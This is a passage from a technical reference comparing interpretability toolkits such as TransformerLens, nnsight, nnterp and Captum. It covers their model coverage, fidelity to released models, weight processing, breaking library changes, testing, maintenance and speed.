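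Only TDHook has a "Yes" for both scoring inputs and patching. A researcher who finds an important token with another attribution library therefore needs a second library to find out what the model does with it. Interpreto comes closest to covering every step that leads to labelled features, but it lacks probes, which Poché and colleagues plan to add.

### Methods with little support

None of the four tables has a column for training-data attribution, and Poché and colleagues say they don't plan to add it to Interpreto. Code for training-data attribution exists outside these toolkits, but users can't expect to find it in the same toolkit as patching or probing.

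The comparisons also have no column for automated circuit discovery, and Interpreto excludes circuit methods. Murano supports path patching, which researchers use to trace circuits by hand. nnterp's Patchscopes function is the only built-in support these comparisons and papers mention for methods that describe activations in words.

Another gap is support for agents. Murano handles single forward passes and text generation of limited length, with one model at a time. Bayat Makou and colleagues defer support for agents that use tools, keep a memory and work over many turns. A user can still record activations from one step of an agent's run, but has to write the code that connects the steps.

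New tools may fill some of these gaps before anyone adds them to a table. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that a researcher can now build an interpretability tool for a few dollars with an AI model's help, but that other people have trouble finding it. The developers of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, started a crowdsourced directory in April 2026 for this reason.

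### What a count of supported models means

TransformerLens is advertised as supporting over 9,000 open models in more than 50 architecture families. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports 48 architectures for the April 2026 release, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0. The growth comes from a new loading path, TransformerBridge, which needs one adapter for each architecture.

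The figure of 9,000 counts separate model releases, so ten fine-tuned copies of one Llama model can count as ten. TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper* describes a program that scans Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and reads the architecture name in each model's configuration file. If the name matches an adapter, the program adds the model to the list. By default it skips models with fewer than 500 downloads, unless they come from an organisation the project recognises as an original source for that architecture.

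A model listed by TransformerLens should work, but it may not have been tested. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.api module* documents separate totals for supported and verified models, and the *TransformerBridge Models* page lists each model's status and verification date. Users should check these details before planning a study around a particular model. They should also check which loading path their code uses, because the older path, which many tutorials still follow, has its own list of models, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*.

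For nnterp, Dumas lists only 26 model classes, but he tested them and found that they work. A class is the Hugging Face code that implements a model design, so `LlamaForCausalLM` covers many Llama releases. He also reports more than 50 model variants in total, and gives the number of architecture families as 16 in one place and 21 in another. None of these numbers is directly comparable with 9,000. The closest comparison is between nnterp's 26 tested classes and the 48 architectures for which TransformerLens 3.0 shipped adapters.

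Bayat Makou and colleagues write that TransformerLens needs support specific to each architecture, which limits its model coverage. It still needs architecture-specific adapters, but nnterp also needs naming rules for each design that departs from the usual patterns. Murano loads its models through nnterp, so its seven ticks apply only to models that nnterp supports, and some of its operations work with only some of those models.

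TDHook and nnsight accept any PyTorch model, the broadest coverage claimed for any of the toolkits. The user can attach code to any part of the network, but has to find out what each part is called and what it returns, so an experiment written for GPT-2 may need changes before it runs on Llama.

Encoder-only and encoder-decoder models get less attention than the decoder-only designs behind most chatbots. Dumas leaves both kinds to future work. Poché and colleagues tested Interpreto on more than 15 architectures, including BERT, BART and T5. TransformerLens has adapters for several encoder-decoder designs and for models, such as LLaVA, that take images as well as text.

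### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models replace the single feed-forward block in a layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, so most of the layer's weights are not used for that token. A toolkit that treats the layer as one block can still record and patch its output, but studying how the model divides work among the experts requires access to the router's scores and the individual experts.

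Seven of the 26 model classes on nnterp's list are mixture-of-experts designs, including Mixtral and OpenAI's gpt-oss. When Dumas wrote, access to the router's scores was still planned as future work, and support for attention probabilities was incomplete for four classes, three of them mixture-of-experts designs. The same model can therefore be ready for a steering experiment but not for a study of attention, a difference that a single "supported" label would hide.

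TransformerLens has adapters for many such models, but the largest are difficult to test. The project's commit messages, mirrored on the code-hosting site GitCode, record what contributors checked. For one Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts design, they tested a tiny version and found that its logits matched the original implementation's exactly. They registered the 35-billion-parameter models as awaiting verification on bigger hardware, along with MiniMax's M2 models, which have over 100 billion parameters. A match on a tiny model is good evidence that the adapter connects the parts correctly, but it doesn't show that the full model will load or that an experiment on it will fit in memory.

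Routing also makes interventions harder to interpret. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that a small numerical error can grow greatly if it causes the router to choose a different expert. A deliberate change to an activation could also change the router's choice. If patching one head sends a later token to another expert, the measured result includes the effect of that switch, and a user who records only the logit difference won't know the switch occurred.

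### Models that aren't transformers

State-space models such as Mamba carry information forward in a hidden state instead of using attention. TransformerLens has experimental adapters for Mamba and Mamba-2 that let users generate text and hook the model's internal projections and convolutions. For Mamba-2, the library can also compute a matrix that plays a role similar to attention, and users can compare this matrix with a transformer's attention patterns. Larson describes the support for state-space and hybrid models as rough and proof-of-concept.

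The library's general verification suite assumed that a model had the parts of a transformer, so the developers also had to write separate tests for Mamba. According to later commit messages, a tiny version of FalconMamba, a related design, passed the standard checks, but these had not yet been run on the 7-billion-parameter model.

Even with a working adapter, some methods may not apply to a model. For example, ablating an attention head has no direct equivalent in a model without attention heads. Recording, probing and steering transfer more easily because they need only a vector at a known place in the network.

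### Large models and remote access

A model can be too large to run even if a toolkit supports it in every other respect. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Ten 80-gigabyte GPUs could not hold them, even before storing any activations. Compressed versions would need less memory, but the scan that fills the TransformerLens list excludes them because the library requires full-precision weights. When version 3.0 came out, its new loading path also lacked the old path's option to split a model across several devices, and Larson listed adding it as work for the following months. Murano uses one GPU by default.

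The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large open models on shared hardware, and researchers send it experiments written with nnsight. Unlike an ordinary commercial service, which accepts a prompt and returns text, NDIF also lets users read and change activations during the run. They can therefore patch a model of 405 billion parameters without owning the machines that hold it. NDIF is a research computing project backed by the US National Science Foundation. Northeastern University developed it in partnership with the Delta supercomputing cluster at the University of Illinois, as NDIF's *The Fabric* explains.

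NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J and an image generator among the hosted models. Researchers can request others, including checkpoints saved during training. NDIF's *NNsight* adds various sizes of DeepSeek-R1 and offers free registration for a key.

NDIF removes the hardware barrier for nnsight users, but it doesn't automatically help users of other toolkits, even closely related ones. For example, nnterp is a thin layer on top of nnsight, yet Dumas was still exploring how it could support NDIF when he published his paper. Users also depend on which models NDIF hosts and how much capacity is available.

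### Browsing features on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a hosted platform where users can look up an autoencoder feature, examine it, and steer a model with it in the browser without writing code. According to the two comparisons that include it, the platform also supports recording, probing and interpreting features, but not patching or training new autoencoders.

Neuronpedia is a good place to check an idea quickly. A user who suspects that a model has a feature for repeated names can search for one and test its effect without installing anything. But a search can find only features from autoencoders that someone has trained and uploaded.

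### Closed models

None of these toolkits lets an outsider study the internals of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. A hook can attach only to a network that the user's software runs, or that a cooperating server runs for the user. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and give customers only text, sometimes with probabilities for a few tokens. Of the operations in the combined table, that leaves only scoring inputs, and only with methods that don't use gradients.

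The remaining methods either change the prompt and compare the responses, as occlusion, MExGen and CELL do, or rely on the model's own account of its behaviour.

NDIF's users work on models without holding a copy of the weights. A developer could in principle offer the same service for a closed model, so the obstacle to supporting closed models isn't purely technical. The developer would have to accept that activations might reveal something about how the model works, and that users could steer the model past its safeguards.

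Until then, outsiders can test a method on open models but can't check what a developer reports about its own models. For example, only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, can read the activations behind its finding that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated some users as native Russian speakers.

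## Whether a tool studies the model as released

An open model is released as a set of weights and the code that runs them, which is usually part of Hugging Face's transformers library. An interpretability toolkit can run that code or substitute its own. If its own code computes something slightly different, the results of an experiment on Llama describe the toolkit's version of the model rather than the released one.

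### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

The original TransformerLens replaces each model's own code with a shared transformer implementation, the `HookedTransformer` class, which has hooks throughout. The library loads the model's released weights into this class. Larson, who maintains TransformerLens, calls this design beautiful in theory, because interpretability code written once worked on every supported model. But contributors had to fit each new architecture into the shared implementation.

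Three other libraries wrap the Hugging Face code and leave the computation to it. With nnsight, the user writes ordinary Python inside a "trace" block, and the library runs it as the forward pass reaches the modules it mentions. With pyvene, the user declares in advance which component to change and how. Dumas built nnterp on top of nnsight to solve a naming problem, which shows up in even the simplest operation. This code reads GPT-2's residual stream after block 5 with the original TransformerLens and then with nnsight:

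```python
# TransformerLens 2
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
stream = cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"]

# nnsight
model = LanguageModel("openai-community/gpt2")
with model.trace(prompt):
    stream = model.transformer.h[5].output[0].save()
```

To switch to Llama, a TransformerLens user changes only the model's name. An nnsight user also has to replace `transformer.h` with `model.layers`, because Hugging Face uses different names for the parts of the two models. nnterp keeps a dictionary of these names for each architecture, so `model.layers_output[5]` works for both. Users can still use the original names for anything nnterp doesn't cover.

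The two snippets also return different numbers for GPT-2. TransformerLens changes the weights as it loads them and, by default, adds a beginning-of-sequence token to the prompt. The running prompt about Mary and John therefore has fifteen tokens in TransformerLens and fourteen in the other library. According to comments in TransformerLens's source code, attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state, and this setting is the usual cause of off-by-one errors in token positions.

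### How a rewritten model can differ

A rewritten model can differ from the original because of a single wrong constant. Llama models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in the query and key vectors, which determine how much attention each token gets. For a pair in the middle of the vector, the angle of rotation is roughly the token's position divided by the square root of a constant called the base. At position 100, that is 1 radian with a base of 10,000 but 0.14 radians with a base of 500,000. A model with the wrong base still runs, but its heads distribute their attention differently.

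TransformerLens' *Releases* lists corrections to how the library reproduces models. Version 2.8.1 corrected the rotary base for the Llama 3.1 series, version 2.9.0 brought several models closer to their behaviour in Hugging Face's transformers library, and version 2.15.1 fixed Llama's rotary embedding code again. Anyone reproducing an older Llama result therefore needs to know which TransformerLens version produced it.

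Rewriting can also undo a deliberate change to a model. The LessWrong page *you can remove gpt2 s layernorm by fine tuning for an hour* includes code for loading a GPT-2 without layer normalisation into TransformerLens. The code has to disable the normalisation again because the library overwrites the constant that had switched it off.

Small differences are harder to judge because rounding makes even two correct programs rarely agree exactly. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives typical sizes for the largest difference between the current library and Hugging Face. With 32-bit numbers and the same attention code, it is usually below 0.00005, and anything from 0.0001 upwards is suspicious. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, differences of up to 0.01 are normal. These are much smaller than the average logit difference of 3.55 on the Mary and John prompts, but they could change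 which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

The guide recommends repeating the comparison with 64-bit numbers to distinguish a bug from rounding. This shrinks rounding error by about eight orders of magnitude but doesn't shrink the effect of a wrong constant. In Mixtral, rounding can also change the choice of expert. TransformerLens's half-precision test of that model gave an error in the logits with a standard deviation of about 0.002.

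### Folding normalisation into the weights

The original TransformerLens also changes the weights deliberately, to make the model easier to analyse. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and rescales the vector to a standard size, giving $\hat{x}$. It then multiplies each number by a learned weight $w$ and adds a learned bias $b$. The next layer multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ and adds its own bias $B$. The library merges the learned parts of the normalisation into that layer:

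$$(\hat{x} \odot w + b)\,W + B \;=\; \hat{x}\,(\text{diag}(w)\,W) + (bW + B)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number. Suppose $\hat{x} = (1, -1)$, $w = (2, 3)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $B = 0$, and $W$ has a single column, $(4, 1)$. Without folding, the normalisation passes on $(2, -2)$ and the next layer returns 8 − 2 = 6. After folding, the normalisation passes on $(1, -1)$, the new matrix column is $(8, 3)$ and the new bias is 1, so the next layer returns 8 − 3 + 1 = 6. The output is the same, but a hook between the two steps records a different activation.

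TransformerLens makes three more changes by default, explained in its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. It centres the weights that write to the residual stream, which is harmless because every later normalisation subtracts the mean. It centres the unembedding matrix, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. It also moves each head's value bias, a constant that the head adds regardless of what it attends to, into the bias of the whole attention block.

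| Change to the weights | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fold normalisation | Vectors between normalisation and the next layer | Output of the next layer |
| Centre writing weights | Residual stream, which loses its mean | Everything computed after normalisation |
| Centre the unembedding | Each individual logit | Probabilities and logit differences |
| Fold value biases | Output of each head | Output of the whole attention block |

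A logit, such as the 18.09 for the correct name in the TransformerLens demo, therefore depends on how the user loaded the model, while the 70% probability doesn't. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on one version of the residual stream may also give different results on the other, even though both models are called GPT-2.

The equivalence holds only for an unaltered run. If the value bias of the earlier head, which writes 6 for "Mary" and 4 for "John", supplies 4 in both cases, then zero ablation on a "Mary" prompt removes all 6 with the released weights. After folding, the 4 belongs to the attention block, so ablating the head removes only 2. Mean ablation and patching give the same result either way because the replacement value also contains the constant. A zero-ablation report is therefore incomplete unless it states how the weights were processed.

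Folding can also conflict with other software. A tutorial from the Tuned Lens project turns it off when loading GPT-2 because the tuned lens applies the final normalisation itself. The centring steps also depend on the architecture. Many newer models, including Llama, use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so the argument for centring doesn't apply to them. According to the library's documentation, only the scale should be folded for RMSNorm.

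### The change in transformers 4.54

Wrapping avoids these differences but makes experiments depend on details of Hugging Face's code. In transformers 4.54, released in 2025, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return their activations as a tensor instead of a tuple with the tensor as its first item. Dumas reports that this change silently broke many interpretability experiments.

The following line shows how. It should add a steering vector `v` to every prompt in a batch:

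```python
with model.trace(prompts):
    model.model.layers[5].output[0][:] += v
```

With eight prompts of fourteen tokens on a model of width 4,096, the expression `output[0]` changes its meaning:

```python
# Before 4.54: output is a tuple
output[0].shape    # (8, 14, 4096), all eight prompts

# From 4.54: output is the tensor itself
output[0].shape    # (14, 4096), the first prompt only
```

The code still runs, but it now steers only the first of eight prompts. If steering should raise a score by 2 points, the average across the eight rises by only 0.25, and the researcher may conclude that the vector is weak. Testing the code on a single prompt wouldn't reveal the fault, because the code does steer the first prompt.

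Reading activations also goes wrong. The expression `output[0][:, -1]` used to return the last token's vector for each prompt, but it now returns the last coordinate of the vector for each token in the first prompt. This is less dangerous because a probe that expects 4,096 numbers will probably raise an error.

The release notes, reposted as *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, list six breaking changes but don't mention that layers stopped returning a tuple. Most users never look at what a single layer returns. The notes describe a refactor that moved the handling of optional outputs, such as attention weights, out of the model code, which may be why the tuple was no longer needed. The original TransformerLens avoided this fault because it implements the layers itself.

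### What nnterp checks when a model loads

nnterp protects users in two ways. Its `layers_output` property always gives the tensor, whichever form the layer returns. A user who goes back to `model.layers[5].output` loses that protection, since nnterp has renamed the layer but not changed what it returns. The library also tests each model as it loads, and Dumas writes that these tests caught the 4.54 change on the first day. They check that:

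- the outputs of modules have the expected shapes;
- attention probabilities sum to 1, if the user has enabled access to them;
- interventions affect the model's output;
- operations that skip layers preserve causality, presumably meaning that a change affects only later computation.

Users can run the full test suite on their own models, which is useful when they have mapped a custom architecture's module names by hand.

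Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness, and says that subtle faults may remain in attention hooks or in how modules are identified. The faulty steering line does affect the output, so only the shape check would catch a fault like it. If a hook returned two heads' attention patterns in the wrong order, the shapes would be right and each pattern would still sum to 1, so the tests could miss the error.

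### Attention weights that the model never stores

Some activations aren't available from the released code because its fast version never stores them. In the plain implementation, which Hugging Face calls "eager", each head computes a full table of attention weights and then uses it to average over tokens. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, each table has 100 million entries, so a layer with 32 heads would need 6.4 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Optimised code such as Flash Attention works through the table in small blocks and keeps only the running result. A hook can record the calculation's inputs and outputs, but not the attention weights.

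Anyone who wants to read or change attention weights therefore has to run the slower code. In nnterp, the user selects the slower code with a setting when loading the model. The library then accesses the weights through an nnsight feature that exposes variables inside a forward pass. Dumas warns that this access can break if a new Hugging Face release renames the variable. Users who need only the residual stream can keep the fast code.

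The current TransformerLens uses the eager attention code for every model, so that its attention hooks always work. Eager and optimised attention are mathematically the same function but add numbers in a different order. The resulting difference from Hugging Face's default is about 0.001 in 32-bit arithmetic according to comments in the library's source, while the debugging guide gives a limit of 0.0005. Either is negligible for most experiments. Memory use is a more serious limitation, because eager attention needs a lot of memory for long prompts, even when the user isn't studying attention.

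### What TransformerLens 3 changed

TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, made wrapping the Hugging Face model its main design. Larson's reasons are that adding models was the library's biggest problem and that any divergence from the Hugging Face version was a "latent source of bugs". The wrapper, `TransformerBridge`, keeps the Hugging Face model and attaches hooks with uniform names. Its adapters map each architecture's parts onto standard components such as `blocks` and `attn`.

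The bridge also keeps the released weights unchanged by default. Users who want the old behaviour call `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which applies the four changes in the table above. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends this mode for the logit lens and for dividing a logit among components. Code for those analyses often multiplies activations directly by the unembedding matrix, and gives wrong shares unless the matrix already includes the final normalisation's weights. The mode is unsuitable for comparing logits with Hugging Face's. It also alters the weights in place, so restoring them requires reloading the model.

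Compatibility mode can bring back the risks of rewriting, since a model that matches Hugging Face exactly when it loads can stop matching once the mode is turned on. For example, Gemma models multiply their token embeddings by a constant during the forward pass. According to TransformerLens' *Contributing*, an adapter has to build such constants into the weights before processing, or compatibility mode gives wrong results.

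In 2025, Dumas described a choice between TransformerLens, which offered a consistent interface, and nnsight, which preserved the model's exact behaviour. He argued that the trade-off wasn't fundamental, and he has turned out to be right for the residual stream and the outputs of whole blocks. Both nnterp and TransformerLens 3 now offer uniform names on top of Hugging Face's own code.

The trade-off remains for activations inside a block. GPT-2 computes the queries, keys and values of all its heads in one multiplication, so the released code has no separate step for each where a hook could attach. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026) shows that the bridge creates these steps by splitting the weight matrix in three, and computes the attention itself instead of calling Hugging Face's function. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components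 package* describes a similar reimplementation for models that use ALiBi position encoding. The basic attention class, by contrast, calls Hugging Face's code and has hooks only before and after it.

So the library still rewrites part of some models, and the old kind of mistake is still possible. The debugging guide lists an error in the base or scaling of the rotation as the most frequent cause of mismatch. When Dumas published nnterp, it avoided this risk by not offering access to queries, keys and values, which he listed as future work. A researcher who needs only the residual stream has no reason to accept the risk, but a study of what individual heads attend to may need that access.

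Users can test the match by running the same token IDs through both versions, with 32-bit precision and eager attention, and comparing the logits. This checks the computation but can't show whether the hooks are labelled correctly. For example, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* equates the older name `hook_resid_mid` with the attention block's output, but the library's code attaches that name to the input of the second normalisation, which is the whole residual stream after attention has added to it. A user who followed the documentation would record $\text{Attn}^l(x^l)$ in place of $x^l + \text{Attn}^l(x^l)$. The two have the same shape, and the logits would still match.

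## Engineering maturity: tests, releases, scale and upkeep

Comparing logits can show that today's version of a toolkit reproduces a model, but a study may rely on that toolkit for a year or more. In that time Hugging Face will change its code, new models will come out, and the toolkit's maintainer may leave. Engineering maturity is how well software copes with such changes. The following checklist is this reference's own, not an established standard:

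- Automated tests run on every change, on models like those that people study.
- The documentation matches the current version.
- Releases have version numbers, and users get a warning before anything disappears.
- Other people can load saved results, such as trained probes or autoencoders.
- Someone has measured speed and memory at current model sizes.
- The licence allows the intended use.
- More than one person can maintain the code.
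- There is a known source of money for that work.

### Eight libraries against the checklist

The table covers the items with dated evidence. A dash means that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, not that the library fails.

| Library | Tests | Releases and deprecation | Upkeep and funds | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 93% coverage (2025) | Release notes announce dropped versions and planned removals | Official tutorial broken since February 2026 | May 2026 |
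| TransformerLens | 75% coverage (2025); some tests disabled (June 2026) | Semantic versioning and a written policy | Two named maintainers; public fundraising in 2025 | September 2026 |
| nnsight | No coverage figure (2025) | – | Named in a Neuronpedia update; NDIF, its remote service, has US government backing | January 2026 |
| SAELens | – | – | Named in the same update | January 2026 |
| circuit-tracer | – | – | The same update mentions circuit tracing | January 2026 |
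| Inseq | No coverage figure (2025) | – | – | 2025 |
| pyvene | No coverage figure (2025) | – | – | 2025 |
| SHAP | – | – | – | – |

There is enough evidence to assess only Captum and TransformerLens. A mention in the title of a Neuronpedia post suggests that people still use a library, but not that its developers test it or fix its bugs.

The coverage figures come from Poupart's comparison of TDHook with other libraries. Coverage is the share of a library's code that runs during its automated tests. Low coverage shows that much of the code is untested, but high coverage is weaker evidence of good testing, because a test can run a line without checking its result.

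Captum has the better test coverage, but high coverage does not keep its official tutorial up to date, and one section has stopped working. In the notes for version 0.8.0, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, the developers warned that they would deprecate Captum Insights, a visualisation tool, in the next major release. According to a bug report on PyTorch's tutorials, they removed it completely in February 2026, which broke the tutorial section that uses it. *Revise Captum setup and remove visualization code* (payal101, 2026) proposed deleting that section on 5 May, but nobody had merged the change at the last check. The broken step plays no part in computing attributions, though a newcomer may not know that.

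The same release added two implementations of influence functions, a form of training-data attribution that most of these toolkits lack. According to Captum, one is slow but exact and is meant for checking faster approximations.

### What TransformerLens tests, and on which models

TransformerLens has several levels of tests, from unit tests of single functions to acceptance tests that load whole models. Its *Tests — AGENTS.md* tells contributors to prefer tiny models, such as attention-only models with one to four layers, because even GPT-2 is slow on the machines that run the automatic checks. The largest model stored for those checks is Gemma 2 2B, but some tests skip Gemma 2 there because it is too large or takes too long. Tests that need several GPUs run only on contributors' own machines.

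Testing on small models is enough to catch many mistakes, such as a hook that returns the wrong shape, but it can't show whether a 70-billion-parameter model will run out of memory halfway through a patching sweep.

TransformerLens' *Test Quarantines* lists every test the project skips and why. In June 2026, the list included three entire files of acceptance tests for the older loading path, one of them for `HookedTransformer`. The stated reason is "CI test pollution", meaning that one test leaves something behind that changes the result of another. Until someone fixes this, according to the document, changes to the internals of `HookedTransformer` "land essentially untested at the acceptance level". The list also includes part of a test that compares patching results between `HookedTransformer` and its replacement, `TransformerBridge`, so researchers who move a patching study from one to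 the other should rerun a known result on both.

Test coverage of the file that defines `HookedTransformer` has fallen too, from 77% in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* (April 2025) to 66% in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (June 2026). The disabled tests probably explain some of the drop, which matters because many tutorials and published experiments still use this older path. The project deserves credit for making its coverage and skipped tests public, since a library that published neither might look healthier while being worse.

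The newer path gets more attention, but its checks have also had gaps. Compatibility mode, which reproduces the old library's changes to the weights, crashed on GLM models. On StarCoder2 it ran but shifted log probabilities by up to 0.032, slightly above the project's tolerance of 0.03. According to the commit history of TransformerLens (*A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*), both faults went unnoticed because the only checks that switched on compatibility mode also needed `HookedTransformer` for comparison, and the maintainers ran their verification sweep without `HookedTransformer`. A code review later found the faults, and contributors fixed them and added tests.

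In another case from that history, a contributor wrote code to load saved results for the Jacobian lens, which reads activations using derivatives summed over many prompts. The first version looked for the number of prompts under the name `n_prompts`, but the original software saves it as `n_done`, so the loader would have rejected every genuine file. The contributor's test files also used the wrong name. A reviewer noticed, and the test now copies the real format. A shared file format needs at least one test on a file written by somebody else's software.

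TransformerLens has also grown very quickly, from adapters for 48 architectures in April 2026 to an advertised total of more than 140 architecture families in September. Commit messages credit Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as co-author of many of the new adapters, and some report problems. The adapter for GIDD, a diffusion language model, has a note that its match with the original model is still unresolved. AI help makes adapters much easier to write, but each one can break when Hugging Face changes its code, and the project names only two maintainers.

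### The end of HookedTransformer

TransformerLens didn't always warn users about changes that could break their code. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer who became its main maintainer in 2024, acknowledges in *TransformerLens 2.0* that code written for version 1.0 might not run on version 1.17, mostly because contributors had renamed items that users' code relied on. Meyer adopted semantic versioning, in which the version number indicates the kind of change in each release. Removing anything requires a new major version, such as 3.0, while additions raise the second number and bug fixes raise the third. When developers rename something, the old name must keep working until the next major version.

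The project has largely kept to this. Meyer listed two deprecated functions or parameters for removal in 3.0, and Larson removed both in that release. piwheels' *transformer-lens* lists at least 25 releases between June 2024 and June 2025.

Under semantic versioning, an update that doesn't break users' code can still change their results. TransformerLens 2.8.1, which corrected the position encoding of Llama 3.1 models, counts as a bug fix because no user had to change any code. But the same script could give different activations before and after the update. A paper should therefore report the full version number rather than just "TransformerLens 2".

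The bigger change is the planned removal of `HookedTransformer`. According to the TransformerLens documentation, the class is deprecated and will be removed in the next major version. Larson writes more tentatively that the maintainers "intend" to remove it and will tell users if the decision becomes official. Neither source gives a calendar date. The class will work throughout the 3.x releases, and the migration guide sets "no hard deadline to migrate" for people whose code still runs and who don't need newer architectures.

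For a simple script, moving to the new path takes three changed lines:

```python
# Before
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")

# After
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The last line is the easiest to forget because the script still runs without it, but returns different logits and activations. Someone comparing new results with a published table could mistake that difference for a finding.

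The bridge also accepts old hook names through aliases. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` still works, though the official name is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. Larson expects these aliases to last through 3.x but calls them a candidate for removal in 4.0, so code that uses the old names may have to change again.

The new loader dropped the settings for loading only a model's first few layers and for changing the length of its context window, and neither has a direct replacement. By September 2026, contributors had added multi-GPU loading, which the bridge lacked at first.

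The project is deprecating `HookedTransformer` fairly carefully, with a replacement, a guide and a long overlap. The weak point is the disabled tests, because users who stay on `HookedTransformer` during the overlap rely on code that the project now tests less thoroughly.

### Who pays for the work

The bridge depended on a small public fundraising appeal. In 2025, its developers asked on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have paid for Meyer's work on the library for the rest of the year.

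One commenter there noted that over 500 public code repositories depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Neel Nanda, who created the library, wrote that he had suggested the application and funded the two months, and disclosed that several of his projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year, and that a test version of the bridge covered 90% of the ways people used the old library.

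The money arrived, but the arrangement was fragile because for at least part of 2025 a library with hundreds of dependent projects relied on grants that covered months at a time. Meyer then had to step back, and Jonah Larson, another software engineer, became the primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson had been contributing since the previous autumn and could consult Meyer, which made the handover much smoother than it would have been after an abrupt departure. Larson doesn't mention funding in the announcement of version 3.0.

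The number of people who know the code well may matter more to users than the budget. For example, in Meyer's first month as maintainer in 2024, he and about 20 contributors worked through the whole of a large backlog of proposed changes, merging around 30.

### Speed and memory

Poupart ran the main published speed comparison, using his own library, TDHook, as the reference. He took the introductory task from the documentation of each of the other libraries, reproduced it in TDHook, and measured time and memory across more than a hundred variations of the settings. Captum's task was integrated gradients, nnsight's was an intervention, and TransformerLens's was recording activations.

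TDHook computed integrated gradients up to twice as fast as Captum when there were several outputs to explain. Captum computes gradients for one output value at a time, which saves memory but takes longer. A generated answer of forty tokens also has many outputs to explain, so Captum could be slower for language models too, depending on how the user defines the target.

Poupart tested TransformerLens before the release of version 3.0 and found that it needed extra memory to convert a model into its own format, and more of it for larger models. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a loader that held both the original and the converted copy would need 32 gigabytes. The bridge keeps the Hugging Face model instead of converting it, so this result may no longer apply to new code.

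These measurements can't rank Captum, nnsight and TransformerLens against each other, because Poupart compared each one with TDHook on a different task, such as computing gradients or recording. He notes that he couldn't reproduce TransformerLens's recording exactly, because that library modifies the model. He ran the tests on a 40-gigabyte share of one GPU, which is too small for a 70-billion-parameter model, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

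Disk space is a smaller concern, but it can matter on shared clusters with per-user storage limits. TDHook needs about half as much disk space as TransformerLens, whose installation includes software for handling Hugging Face models.

Developers sometimes credit a tool with speed that comes from its method. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes its program as 100 times faster than typical patching-based alternatives. The program uses a single run to trace which parts of a model contributed to a prediction, whereas patching needs a new run for every component it tests. Even a well-written patching library couldn't close that gap, and the two methods produce different kinds of evidence.

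### Tools that get left behind

Meta's LM Transparency Tool is an example of how research software ages, since the models it offers by default, GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, are all now old. It runs in a web browser and shows the flow of information through a model as a clickable graph. Tufanov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters on a single machine.

The tool gets its activations from TransformerLens, which in 2024 meant using the `HookedTransformer` class. When that class is removed, someone will have to rewrite the connection or keep an old version of the library installed. An old version keeps existing results reproducible but can't load newer architectures, so the tool would work for little beyond the models in its paper. An "archived" label on the repository would be the clearest warning of this, but software can stop being useful without one, so it is safer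 to check the date of the last release and try to load a recent model.

New features are risky to depend on even in a well-maintained library, because they may be removed. In Meyer's first month, TransformerLens gained `HookedSAETransformer`, a class for inserting sparse autoencoders into a model. He removed it just before version 2.0 and referred its users to SAELens. That was probably the right decision, since a specialised library can maintain the feature better, but anyone who had built on the class in those few weeks had to start again.

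### A mature library with disputed scores

Captum is hard to judge by the checklist because researchers don't agree on what many of its scores mean. It has thorough tests, documented releases and a large set of methods, and it looks mature apart from the broken tutorial. But a Shapley value can depend on what replaces a missing word, as with "short" in the invented film review. A library can compute the value correctly for any replacement, so its tests can't show which replacement is right.

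Poupart checked TDHook's attribution methods against Captum's, which is a sensible way to find programming errors. But if both libraries apply the same formula with the same baseline, their agreement is no evidence that the baseline was a good choice. Agreement between Inseq and Captum is weak evidence even that the code is correct, because Inseq took many of its methods from Captum.

It is better to rate Captum's software on the checklist and state separately what its scores can support. It is reasonable to object to calling software mature when its output may mislead people, because scores from a polished library seem more authoritative than scores from a folder of research scripts. But lowering Captum's rating for this reason would hide what needs fixing. Its developers can quickly correct a tutorial, but they can't determine through better engineering which baseline represents the absence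 of a word. Mature software also helps researchers investigate why two methods disagree, which they can do only if each method gives the same numbers every time.

Activation patching measures an actual change in a model's output, so its results are easier to interpret than most attribution scores. But in June 2026, researchers who used `HookedTransformer` for patching were relying on a class whose acceptance tests the project had disabled.

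## Which parts are ready to be standardised

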